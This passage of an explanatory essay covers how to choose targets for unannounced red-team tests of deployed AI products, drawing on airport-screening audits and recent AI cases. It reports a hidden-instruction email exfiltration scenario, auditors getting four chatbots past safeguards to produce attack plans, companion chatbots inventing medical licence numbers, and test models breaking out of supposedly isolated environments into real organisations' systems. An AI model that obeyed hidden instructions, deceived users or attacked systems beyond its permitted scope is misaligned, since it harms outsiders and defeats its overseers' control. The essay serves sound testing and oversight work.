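# Choosing What to Test in Unannounced Red-Teaming of Deployed AI Systems

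## What unannounced adversarial testing is

Unannounced adversarial testing is the authorized attack of a system already in use, without warning the people who build, run or monitor it. Airports, banks and government agencies face such tests, and companies can run them on artificial intelligence (AI) products too. A tester can attack only a small share of the possible targets, so someone has to choose among them.

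The attackers in such a test are called a red team, a name that comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The practice later appeared in American Cold War simulations and in the security tests that the National Security Agency pioneered in the 1980s. The paper's working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. An unannounced test of a product in use lacks both conditions, because the environment is live and most of the developer's staff do not know about the test.

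### Systems, integrations, failure modes and targets

A deployed system is an AI product in real use. It includes the model (the trained network that produces the output), the instructions the company gives the model, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can operate and the people who supervise it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a typical case, a language-model office assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private company data.

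The assistant's link to the mailbox is an integration, a connection that lets an AI system read from or act on other software, data or accounts. A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong. In CSET's example, the assistant follows instructions that an attacker has hidden for it, collects company data and sends it to the attacker. The assistant, its mailbox connection and the failure mode of following hidden instructions together make up a target, which is what a single test addresses.

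Changing any one of the three changes the target. CSET notes that a tool for tricking the assistant into emailing secrets does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant will destroy digital infrastructure on its own when all its users mean well. Some targets need no integration. In another of CSET's examples, a general chatbot gives false legal advice to someone who then relies on it in court, and the product's only contact with the world is the chat window.

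A test of the model alone would miss much of this. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams for focusing on models and neglecting the applications around them, even though every point where an AI component joins an existing system gives an attacker a chance to manipulate inputs or intercept outputs. They also want red teams to question the plan before anyone builds anything, and they object to treating red-teaming as a search for ways to break a finished product. Unannounced testing is largely that kind of search, so in their view it can be only one part of a red team's work.

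### Who knows about the test, and when

People in computer security usually distinguish between overt and covert tests. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an overt test as one that the organisation's IT staff know about and consent to. In a covert test, the IT staff do not know, but upper management does and has given permission. NIST adds that covert testing may come with or without warning. A covert test can therefore be announced, for example if staff are told that an attack is due this quarter but not where or on which day.

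Even an unannounced test usually has a control group, the few people who know about it and can stop it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how the control group works when testers attack the live production systems of banks and other financial firms. It follows the European Central Bank's scheme for such red-team tests, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The control group should be as small as possible but senior enough to reach the management board, and the test goes by a codename. The regulation defines the defenders, or blue team, as unaware of the test, and they can include staff at outside suppliers. Including suppliers' staff matters for AI products because a company may rent its model from another firm whose monitoring staff could see the attack.

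If a defender detects the attack while the test is running, the control group may tell that person about the test to keep the news from spreading, provided the authority's test managers agree. Everyone else finds out at the end, when testers and defenders replay the attack together.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a team of investigators that gives the agency being tested no advance notice at all. Officials learn of the covert operation at a briefing afterwards, where they also hear the results and any suggested remedies.

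How much secrecy a test needs depends on what it is meant to find out. If the email attack is meant to test whether the model follows hidden instructions, the incident responders (the staff who investigate alarms and shut things down) could know about it without much harm, as long as nobody changes the product. If it is meant to test whether the product team keeps its filters current and reads its own alerts, that team must not know. If it is meant to test whether the responders notice data leaving the company and cut the connection in time, warning them would ruin the test.

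Warning an AI product's team about a test can change even what the test finds about the model, because the team can rewrite the instructions, tighten a filter or switch to another version of the model at short notice. The model may also respond differently to input that resembles a test, such as a mailbox with only four messages, so making the input realistic is worth some effort even when there is no one to tip off.

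### Who runs the tests

A company's own red team starts with the most access. It can read the product's instructions, ask for accounts at any level of privilege and check the logs afterwards. This access helps it test in depth, but a real outsider would have none of it. When the same people test from both outside and inside, NIST recommends that they attack from outside first, before they learn things about the network that an adversary would not know. In-house testers also tend to know the people they are testing. Under EU law, a financial firm may use its own testers but must bring in external ones every three tests, and a mixed team counts as internal.

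A public authority can attack without the target's cooperation if the law gives it that power. GAO's investigators limit themselves to what the public can get. They forge documents with hardware, software and materials on general sale, so that a success shows what a criminal of moderate means could do. They tried false driver's licences at 24 sites where truck drivers give samples for drug tests, and got into all of them. For an AI product, the equivalent would be an ordinary customer account and freely available attack tools. An authority can also supervise a test that others carry out. In the European bank tests, the authority's staff check the plans and follow each phase, while the bank hires the attackers.

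Outside testers are either contractors or independent researchers. A contractor has whatever access the client grants, which can grow during the test. Under the European rules, the control group may give a stuck tester a "leg-up", meaning information or access to a system, so that the attack can continue to its next stage. The result then shows what an attacker could do once past the barrier, but not whether one would get past it. An independent researcher may have only a user account and no permission from anyone, in which case there is no control group and nobody can call off the test. Majumdar and colleagues recommend legal safe harbour for researchers who follow good-faith rules.

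Access and equipment limit what these testers can find. CSET illustrates this with the example of testing a bank vault. A team given lockpicks and rope tests the building, while a team given personnel files tests whether a caller can talk an employee into opening the door. The lockpicks might spoil the second test, since an employee who saw them would become suspicious.

### What advance notice does to results

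The European Commission's reason for keeping tests secret is that security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than on a normal working day, which changes the outcome. NIST likewise considers covert testing the better guide to everyday security, because administrators are not on their guard. The best evidence of this effect comes from American airports.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for screening at about 440 commercial airports. It tests that screening by sending people through with hidden guns or simulated bombs. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), two TSA offices, Inspection and Security Operations, ran such tests. Inspection looked for weaknesses anywhere in the system, including the procedures and the machines. Security Operations tested only whether screeners followed standard procedures, and local TSA staff ran much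 of this testing at their own airports.

In fiscal year 2015, TSA headquarters checked the local results by having a contractor run the same type of test at 40 airports where local staff had already run it. An earlier GAO audit, also titled *Aviation Security* (September 2016), reports that results differed at most of the 40 airports and that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials took this to mean that the earlier pass rates had probably overstated how well screeners performed. The figures are classified, so the size of any overstatement is not public.

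TSA officials had already suspected a problem, because some airports reported much better detection than others on the same tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise, and one small airport resorted to using new hires, the National Guard and the FBI. Micah Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests several ways screeners may learn of a test. They may know the testers or recognise them as government employees. Testers who feel a kinship with the defenders may give themselves away unintentionally, and some may tip off a friend. GAO's 2007 testimony followed concerns that top TSA managers were also leaking word of coming tests to screeners.

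The contractor comparison is hard to interpret because different people ran the two sets of tests at different times, and TSA was still looking for causes when GAO reported. The contractor's staff may have been better at hiding things. Preparation can also differ. GAO later found that about 80 local teams were assembling their own fake bombs and test bags, partly from parts they bought themselves, and TSA officials said this variation could make an item easier or harder to find.

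Later evidence makes it more plausible that leaks explain at least part of the gap. TSA set up headquarters teams to repeat the local scenarios, and GAO compared the two sets of results over three six-month periods in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters teams found lower detection rates in all three periods, and the differences exceeded TSA's tolerance. For checked baggage, the results agreed within that tolerance. Screeners don't meet the owners of checked bags, so recognizing a tester would help them less there, which is consistent with the leak explanation but doesn't prove it.

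GAO's auditors also found leaks themselves. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the test, as he routinely did. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often knew a test was on because the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test the auditors watched, but failed many tests by the headquarters teams.

The contractor's gap narrowed during a further six months of testing, which TSA attributed to better communication with the airports. The gap may have narrowed because local tests had become harder to anticipate, or because screeners had grown wary of the contractor.

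The bias should run in the same direction for AI products, because product teams and incident responders have the same reasons to look good and more ways to prepare. Its size cannot be estimated from airport tests, even if TSA published the figure, because attention in the moment affects a screener's result heavily and a model's much less.

### Keeping a test secret

Inspection redesigned its tests in 2016, and GAO's auditors watched four of them at one airport. The team told the airport's security director, the ranking TSA official there, immediately before testing began. It tested two checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, because once screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, nobody can reliably stop the news from reaching the next. Testers carry a detailed story about why they are traveling, and they may not test at the same airport again within a set period.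 Security Operations gave its local teams simpler rules. They had to vary the hour and day of their tests and could never recruit testers from the airport being tested.

The practice of notifying one official at the last moment can be used for software almost unchanged. Someone outside the red team must be able to confirm that an attack is a drill before responders take a product offline or call the police, and NIST describes a trusted third party for that role. That person also needs the power to end the test, because attacks on live systems can crash them or expose real data. GAO's investigators stop testing as soon as they find a significant and immediate threat to public safety.

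Simultaneous tests are easier to run in software, where one team can attack ten products in the same hour. They are also easier to detect. If all the attacks come from one network address, or from accounts opened on the same afternoon, a single search of the logs will connect them.

Stopping after the first round is harder because a model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. A tester may need many attempts to learn anything, and each can leave a record. Working slowly helps testers avoid detection. NIST notes that covert teams slow down their scans to stay "under the radar", which takes more time and money.

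Limits on reusing testers need the most rethinking, because the product team never sees a tester's face. It can instead recognize a tester by an account with no history, a familiar payment card or a sentence from last month's attack. Reusing a prompt is much like reusing a test bag at an airport, but stored logs make the problem worse. A team that identifies one test can search old conversations for earlier ones and block their exact wording without fixing the weakness. A red team therefore has to retire accounts, addresses and attack texts, much as Inspection keeps its testers away from airports they have recently visited. In-house teams have the added problem that colleagues can read the access requests and budget lines a test generates, though codenames help somewhat.

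### Two hundred products and forty tests

Covert tests are scarce partly because they must be kept secret. NIST describes them as often slow and expensive, and as riskier than overt tests. The European rules for banks require at least 12 weeks for the active attack alone.

A hypothetical company has 200 AI products in use, including one that answers customers' questions, one that reads staff email, one that writes code and one that pays invoices. Its red team can run 40 unannounced tests a year. At the banks' pace, 40 tests would keep more than nine teams busy all year, so this figure assumes much shorter tests.

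At forty tests a year, the red team could test each of the 200 products once in five years. But each test covers only one target, and a product contains many. Suppose each product has three integrations, and five failure modes could arise through each integration. The company then has 200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 targets. Forty tests cover 1.3 per cent of them, so testing every target once would take 75 years, even if the company added no products and changed none of the existing ones.

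## Deciding what the tests are meant to show

The hypothetical company's red team needs to decide what its 40 tests are for before it chooses targets, because each aim calls for a different way of choosing. It may want to find the worst failures before an attacker does, or to estimate how common failures are across all 3,000 targets. It may also want to keep product teams careful, including the many it never tests.

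### What each aim requires

A red team looking for the worst failures should test where they are likely and would do the most damage. A product that pays invoices could send money to a criminal, so it deserves more attention than one that tells customers the opening hours. Testers should also be free to depart from the plan. If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the product behave oddly, investigating that will probably teach them more than moving on to the next planned test.

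To estimate how common failures are, testers must choose targets at random, so that every target has a known probability of selection. They must then attack every target drawn with roughly the same effort, without swapping dull targets for promising ones. Suppose they draw 40 of the 3,000 targets and find failures in eight. Their best estimate is that 20 per cent of all targets, or 600, would fail the same kind of test. Because the sample is small, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 10 to 35 per cent, or roughly 300 to 1,050 targets.

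Teams are more careful when they expect that they could be tested. If the red team always tests the 40 riskiest products, the other 160 teams will eventually work this out and have less reason to read their alerts. If the red team instead draws one product at random from all 200 for each test, every team has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one test a year. A team tested in March has to stay careful for the rest of the year, because its product goes back into the draw. The red team can weight the draw towards dangerous products, as long as no team can rule out being tested. Teams also have to know that tests happen, and failing one has to have a consequence, such as a delayed release.

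### Where the aims conflict

The sharpest conflict is between finding the worst failures and estimating how common they are. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 targets have a flaw that would let an outsider steal money or data on a large scale. Testing 40 targets chosen at random would find an average of 0.4 such flaws, and would miss all 30 about two times in three, even if every test detected any flaw in its target.

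Now suppose the red team's judgement is good enough to pick out 300 suspicious targets that contain 20 of the 30 flaws. Forty tests among those 300 would find 2.7 flaws on average, and would find none only about one time in twenty. That is far better for finding flaws, but the failure rate among the suspicious targets is 6.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent across the whole company. A director who took the red team's results for the company's failure rate would overestimate it by a factor of nearly seven. The director could not correct the mistake from the results, because nobody tested the other 2,700 targets, which contain the remaining ten flaws.

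Choosing by risk also makes the tests easier to predict. The teams behind the invoice product and a modest internal search tool can both guess that the red team worries only about the first. Testing in depth adds to the problem, because a serious attempt to steal money through the invoice product could take weeks, and the red team could have used that time to surprise several other teams with quicker tests.

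Estimation and deterrence fit together better, since a lottery serves both, but they conflict over which attack to use. Testers who want to add up their results should use the same attack, or closely comparable ones, on every target. But teams will learn to recognise a repeated attack, as airport screeners learned to recognise a test bag, and will then guard only against that attack. Changing the attack each time makes it harder to recognise but also makes the results harder to compare. If more products fail in autumn than in spring, the autumn attacks may have been better.

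The company can split its budget among the aims, but each aim then gets fewer tests. If only 20 of the 40 tests went to a random draw and four of them found failures, the estimate would still be 20 per cent, but the interval would widen to about 8 to 42 per cent.

According to GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), TSA used one covert testing programme at American airports for two of these purposes, identifying vulnerabilities and measuring how well security performed. The audit's title describes the programme as risk-based. If inspectors choose where to go and what to try to smuggle based on risk, the pass rate measures security in those places against those attacks, and may be a poor guide to airports in general.

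The auditors' advice was mostly useful for finding vulnerabilities. They wanted TSA to record whether the screener, the procedure or the equipment caused each failure, and to consider repeating covert tests to see if a remedy had worked. TSA later added a field for the cause to its database. Knowing the cause lets TSA do more than count the failure, because it can fix the same problem at airports that no inspector has visited. Similarly, tracing a failure in one AI product to a faulty filter can lead to repairs in other products that share the filter.

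### Choosing by likely harm

Developers that have described their own testing put most weight on finding serious failures. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise testers to start with a possible real-world harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They think starting from a favourite attack is less likely to produce findings that matter.

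Red teams narrow the choice of tests by asking what a system can do and where people use it. A small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so testing for that would waste time. A larger model might follow them. The same model is also a greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. Teams imitate both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, which widens the range of harms they can look for.

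Because Microsoft's red team looked for likely harms, counting the failures it found across a hundred products would not estimate how often Microsoft's products fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the related point that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking". A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that can measure only harms someone has already defined, while a red team can look for harms nobody has defined yet. For example, Microsoft's testers connected a persuasive model to speech software to find out whether it could run a scam from start to finish.

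OpenAI chooses in a similar way when it brings in outside experts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four goals: discovering new risks, finding ways round existing safeguards, adding expert knowledge, and getting an independent assessment. The list does not include estimating how common failures are or keeping product teams careful. To choose areas for testing, OpenAI can draw on threat modelling, a structured way to identify and rank what could go wrong. This takes into account early test results, past problems with its content policies and the uses it expects. OpenAI gave priority to areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, a language model, while misinformation and bias mattered more for DALL-E 3, which makes images.

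OpenAI's staff generally decide first where to look, because they know the model best, and outside experts can then widen the search. This is a sensible way to find failures but is less suited to independent assessment, because experts who look where the developer points them can vouch for what they find there but are less able to say whether those were the right places to look. The hypothetical company would have the same problem if product teams helped choose the targets.

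Some measurement can come later. Ahmad and colleagues describe how findings from human testers can become automated evaluations that a developer can rerun on each new version of a model. Microsoft built an automation tool called PyRIT once it had too many products to test entirely by hand. A company could use such tools for some of its measurement and save its scarce unannounced tests for other questions. Automated prompts can measure how a model responds, but not whether anyone on the staff would notice an attack.

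### Choosing by popularity

Outsiders have less to go on than developers do, and several have picked the most widely used products. In the most prominent case, the US audit office GAO covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, as its *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) describes. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked for a study of how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

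The investigators used survey and web-traffic data to select four widely used American platforms, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They wrote two scenarios, one about mass casualties and one about economic harm from an attack on the electrical grid, and assigned two platforms to each at random. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), a summary of the findings, adds that they chose the scenarios after talking with experts.

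Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and GAO says each platform produced information that could help someone plan an attack in less than 12 hours. The auditors judged the plans largely viable after research, site visits and interviews with experts. They withheld the prompts and did not disclose which platform produced which result.

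Popularity is a reasonable guide to how much harm a weakness could do, because more people could abuse a weakness in a popular product. A less popular product with a smaller safety staff could well have weaker safeguards, so popularity is a poor guide to where safeguards are weakest. Choosing the four most-used platforms therefore suited the purpose of showing that a serious failure was possible in products many people rely on, and one success per platform was enough to show this.

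The tests could not show how common such failures are. The investigators succeeded on all four platforms, but they tried only one scenario on each, so this doesn't establish a failure rate of 100 per cent. MeriTalk reports that the auditors agreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that there were too few trials for statistical significance and no basis for comparing platforms. Assigning the scenarios at random guards against the suspicion that the investigators gave each platform the task it would handle worst, but the four most popular platforms are still not a random sample of AI products.

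A product's name doesn't fully describe what the investigators tested, because safeguards can vary with the account and the model version. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told the investigators that its moderation differs between accounts and that their paid American accounts carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones, FedScoop reports. If so, an investigator with a free account might have met stricter safeguards. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), though OpenAI ran that check itself.

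Anthropic also objected that the auditors had no comparison with someone working without AI, so they could not measure what the chatbots added. The audit office concedes that the information was not new but says the danger is speed, because the platforms assembled plans in hours rather than weeks or months. But IBTimes UK reports that the office also told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The tests are good evidence that determined users could get past the safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how much that helps an attacker. Any red team looking for the worst failures faces the same objection, since getting forbidden output from a product doesn't establish how much harm the output would do.

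Secrecy let the investigators watch how the companies reacted. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the investigators could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. However, choosing platforms by popularity has a weakness as a way to keep developers careful, because they can predict whether they will be tested. Makers of the four largest platforms can expect to be on the next list, with smaller developers left off.

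The British consumer organisation Which? also chose what to test by popularity, but asked ordinary questions. For *Can AI answer your money questions?*, researchers used search trends to pick 15 common questions about personal finance and put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot and Perplexity. They marked every answer for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. Gemini scored highest, at 68 per cent. Copilot scored 66, and ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last at 60.

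Questions based on search trends are close to what people really ask, so the scores reflect everyday performance better than any result from the adversarial tests. The scores are still rough, because the researchers selected the questions instead of drawing them at random, and 15 questions are too few for a two-point lead to mean much. Common questions are also unlikely to produce a rare and disastrous answer.

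### Broad checks and known failures

A simple check can cover many more products. *Echte medewerker moeilijker te bereiken door chatbot* (de Witte, 2026) reports on a study of customer service at 100 companies by the Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond. At 35 of them, customers could not save their conversation with the chatbot. Checking for a save button takes far less work than getting past a safeguard, which helps explain how Consumentenbond could cover 100 companies when the American auditors covered four platforms. The figure describes only those 100 companies unless they were a random sample, in which case the true share would probably lie between 26 and 45 per cent, a narrower range than 40 tests can give.

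Consumentenbond also surveyed members of its consumer panel, and seven in ten of those who had used a customer-service chatbot said they got no answer to their question. Surveying users is an easy way to learn about failures they can see, but it would not reveal that a chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a document, because the user might never find out.

Testers can also start from a known failure and look for it in other systems. In June 2026 the Pennsylvania newsroom Spotlight PA did this with chatbots that pose as doctors, in a story that WTOP republished. A state task force had been looking since February for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and its work had led the state to sue Character.AI, a role-playing site. Spotlight PA wanted to know whether similar products did the same.

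The newsroom used online articles and message boards to identify ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter then chose a ready-made doctor character, or created one by writing a description, gave it a list of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) supplied false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when asked, including "12345". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to hold a licence under the same circumstances.

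This way of choosing products worked well for finding failures. The tests showed that the problem went beyond the company the state had sued, and the contrast with the general chatbots suggests that developers can avoid it. The method was less suited to estimating how common the problem is. Articles and message boards are more likely to mention products that people talk about, possibly because something has gone wrong with them, so obscure sites had little chance of making the list.

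The count also depends on what counts as a failure. Replika's character at first said it could not give medical advice, and gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor. Kindroid argued that its model was playing the role its user had set up, and that its terms of service rule out medical advice. A tester who accepted that defence would report fewer failures from the same conversations, so a red team needs to define failure before it starts counting.

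The story also gives some slight evidence about deterrence. Replika told the newsroom that it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns raised in the lawsuit against Character.AI. If that is true, action against one company changed how another behaved. A red team hopes for a similar effect when it tests one product to keep the teams behind the others careful. But the only evidence is the company's own statement, which leaves unclear whether it took the measures before or after the reporter obtained the false licence number. A lawsuit is also a much bigger threat than a failed internal test, so the hypothetical company should expect a weaker effect unless its managers attach serious consequences to the results.

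## Listing what can be tested and what must be left out

Before the red team can rank targets or draw them at random, it needs a test list, meaning a list of every target it knows about. Statisticians call this a sampling frame. A target missing from the list cannot be selected by either method.

The law requires most American federal agencies to publish a similar list, an inventory of their AI uses, every year. The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory shows how long such a list can get and what tends to be missing from it, although it was not designed for red teams.

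### What to count

The agencies count "use cases". The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to further its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Because each purpose is counted separately, one piece of software can appear several times. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists transcribing meetings, sorting incoming email and drafting documents as separate uses, although all three rely on Microsoft's M365 Copilot assistant.

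A red team could treat Copilot as one product, but it would still want to know what the agency uses it for. When Copilot sorts incoming email, anyone can send it malicious text by emailing the agency, a way in that an attacker may not have when it drafts a memo.

The hypothetical company could count models instead. Its 200 products might run on a dozen models, so the list would be short, but it would put the product that pays invoices on the same line as the one that tells customers the opening hours. Counting versions would make the list too long, because every software update would add a line.

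Products are the best unit for unannounced tests because each product has a team that maintains it and reads its alerts, and the test is partly of that team. But one product can have several configurations. For example, the finance department might let the invoice product pay small bills without approval, while another department lets it only draft payments. These configurations would give a thief very different opportunities. The red team should list a configuration separately if it differs from the others in the data it can reach or the actions it can take.

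### What to record

For each entry, the red team needs to know who uses the product, what data it can reach, what it can do without a person's approval, which model it runs on and when it last changed. The users should include people who have no account but whose text the product reads, such as the suppliers who send invoices to the invoice product. The date of the last change matters because a new model or permission can invalidate earlier test results.

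For the federal AI inventory, OMB asks agencies what problem each system should solve, who sold it, when it went into operation and whether it involves personal information. The inventory has no field for the model version, the connected tools, the permitted actions or the last change. A tester reading an entry could learn that a system handles personal data but not whether it can send that data to anyone.

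Agencies must give more detail in the inventory about deployed "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for an important decision, including whether they monitor the system for harm and whether it has a fail-safe. This information would help a red team judge whether anyone is likely to notice an attack. However, more than 85 per cent of these entries lack some of the required risk information, according to a study by the Brookings think tank, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

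A company can get much of the information without asking the product teams. Purchasing records show which models it rents, access-control systems show which data and accounts a product can open, and release logs show when a product last changed. These records are also less likely to be wrong than a form that a busy manager fills in from memory. Using them helps keep tests secret too, because a product team that is asked for a list of its integrations in May may connect the request with an attack in June. Questions that only the product teams can answer should go to all 200 teams at once, on a fixed date each year.

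The finished list would be valuable to a real attacker, so few people should have access to it.

### Missing entries and unregistered AI

Official lists of AI uses can be badly wrong even when the law requires agencies to keep them. GAO examined 20 agencies' early inventories and found that only five had complete information for every use. The other 15 had missing or inaccurate data, and two inventories included software that the agencies later decided was not AI.

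Changes in reporting rules can affect the length of an AI inventory more than changes in the technology. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said there had been no major change in actual use and attributed the increase to fuller reporting, which now included research projects. A tester working from the 2024 list could have reached only about 4 per cent of the uses NASA listed a year later, though many of the added uses were not yet in operation and so were poor candidates for a live test.

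Widely used tools may also not be listed individually. OMB considers it impractical to list every instance of commercial office software, so it lets agencies report 20 common uses in bulk unless they are high-impact. These include sorting email, writing code and managing security controls, all of which would interest an attacker. An OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest agencies have given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

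The inventory deliberately excludes the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. Brookings adds that the inventory does not account for AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, brought into agencies. These gaps are documented, so a tester can at least identify them.

Unregistered AI is a bigger problem. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's report on a GAO audit. Its first inventory, in March 2026, had seven entries, which officials described as in early development. Yet officials had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes, and a senator had asked in 2024 why the agency did not report it, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. If those fraud tools are still in use, the inventory omits them.

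An employee might paste customer records into a free chatbot, or a supplier might add an AI feature to software the company already owns. Neither the chatbot nor the feature would appear on the test list, so the red team would miss both, whether it chose from the list by risk score or by lottery. Unregistered products probably also fail more often than registered ones, since nobody has reviewed them or given them filters.

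The company can estimate how many products it has missed by comparing two lists from separate sources. Suppose product teams have registered 180 products, network records show 100 products exchanging data with AI suppliers, and 80 products appear on both lists. The company then knows about 180 + 100 − 80 = 200 products. Of the 180 registered products, 80 (44 per cent) appear in the network records. If the same share of all products appears there, the estimated total is 100 ÷ (80/180) = 225, which means about 25 products are on neither list.

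This calculation assumes that registered products are as likely as unregistered ones to appear in network records. But an employee who hides a tool from the register may also run it on a private phone, so 25 is probably too low. The estimate also doesn't show where the missing products are. To find them, the company has to search expense claims and software licences, or promise staff that they won't be punished for disclosing them.

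### Eight thousand targets and their shared parts

The earlier figure of 3,000 targets may be too low. Suppose the red team writes out the list and finds five integrations per product and eight failure modes per integration. The company would have 200 × 5 × 8 = 8,000 targets. Forty tests a year would cover 0.5 per cent of them, and testing each target once would take 200 years. If half the products also have a second configuration, the total rises to 12,000.

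The red team can shorten the list by grouping products that share parts. The 200 products have 1,000 integrations in total, but they may use only 25 kinds of connector, such as one for mailboxes and another for the customer database. Pairing each kind with eight failure modes gives 200 combinations, which the red team could work through in five years. It can also group products by model or by filter, and one product will belong to several groups.

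Grouping also shows where a single flaw would do the most damage. If 90 products rely on the same filter, an attacker who bypasses it in one has a good chance of bypassing it in the other 89.

The red team should label the 8,000 entries with their shared parts but not merge them. The same mailbox connector may let one product read messages and another delete them, and a merged entry would hide that difference. How far a result for one product applies to the rest of its group depends on such details. Reliable records for the labels can also be hard to find. According to Brookings, most entries in the 2025 federal inventory give no details of how the system was developed. An analyst would therefore struggle even to group them by supplier.

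### Targets that testers should not attack live

Some targets belong on the list but are too dangerous for a live, unannounced test. If testers trick a hospital's triage assistant into ignoring urgent cases, real patients wait longer for care. If they get a product to delete records, the records are still gone when the test ends. An attack that exposes one customer's data to the testers is a privacy breach, even if they never show it to anyone else.

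Other attacks could harm people outside the company. An assistant that obeys a hidden instruction to forward a message to all its contacts will send it to customers, suppliers and perhaps journalists. None of them agreed to take part in the test, and the control group can't recall the messages.

This limits testing most where failures matter most. Brookings counts 166 AI uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs that support health and medical services and 170 at the Department of Justice that support law enforcement. Leaving out every such product would make the programme safe but of little use, so the red team should exclude individual targets within a product instead. It might rule out attacks on the order of the triage assistant's queue, for example, but still test whether the assistant reveals an invented patient's record.

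Product teams should not decide these exclusions on their own, because they have an interest in avoiding tests. Federal agencies have a similar incentive to avoid the high-impact label, which brings extra safety duties. FedScoop reports that agencies presumed 110 uses in the 2025 inventory were high-impact and then decided they were not. Brookings matched entries across two years and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the cases, the stated reason was that AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Some of these changes may be correct, but a vague exemption gives agencies wide discretion over which uses to exempt.

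Excluded targets should stay on the list, with the reason for the exclusion and a date for reviewing it, because criminals can still attack them. If the company deletes 800 excluded targets from its list of 8,000, its reports will appear to cover everything when they cover only 7,200.

### When tests reach strangers

In July 2026, two AI developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real organisations. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Just over a week later, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to three organisations. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Claude had broken out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

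Anthropic's own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), puts more of the blame on the set-up. Anthropic had asked its models to break into fictional companies in an environment run by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two firms, and neither firm noticed.

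In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, software the model published during the exercise ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company the model had not known existed. A third model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it looked for alternatives and got into a real company's application.

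The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

Nobody had meant to test these three organisations, so they had no control group. The incidents matter for a red team because they began in the kind of sealed environment it might use to avoid harming anyone. Anthropic believes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and telling the models which systems were off limits could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The red team should do all of this and also check that its invented companies don't share a name with real ones.

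Six of the 141,006 runs reached a stranger, or about one in 23,500. That risk would be negligible for a red team that ran 40 tests a year by hand. But a red team that used AI agents and needed 1,000 runs per test would make 40,000 runs a year, and at the same rate one or two would reach a stranger. The rate at another organisation could be much higher or lower, depending on how well it seals its test environment.

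### Permission to attack

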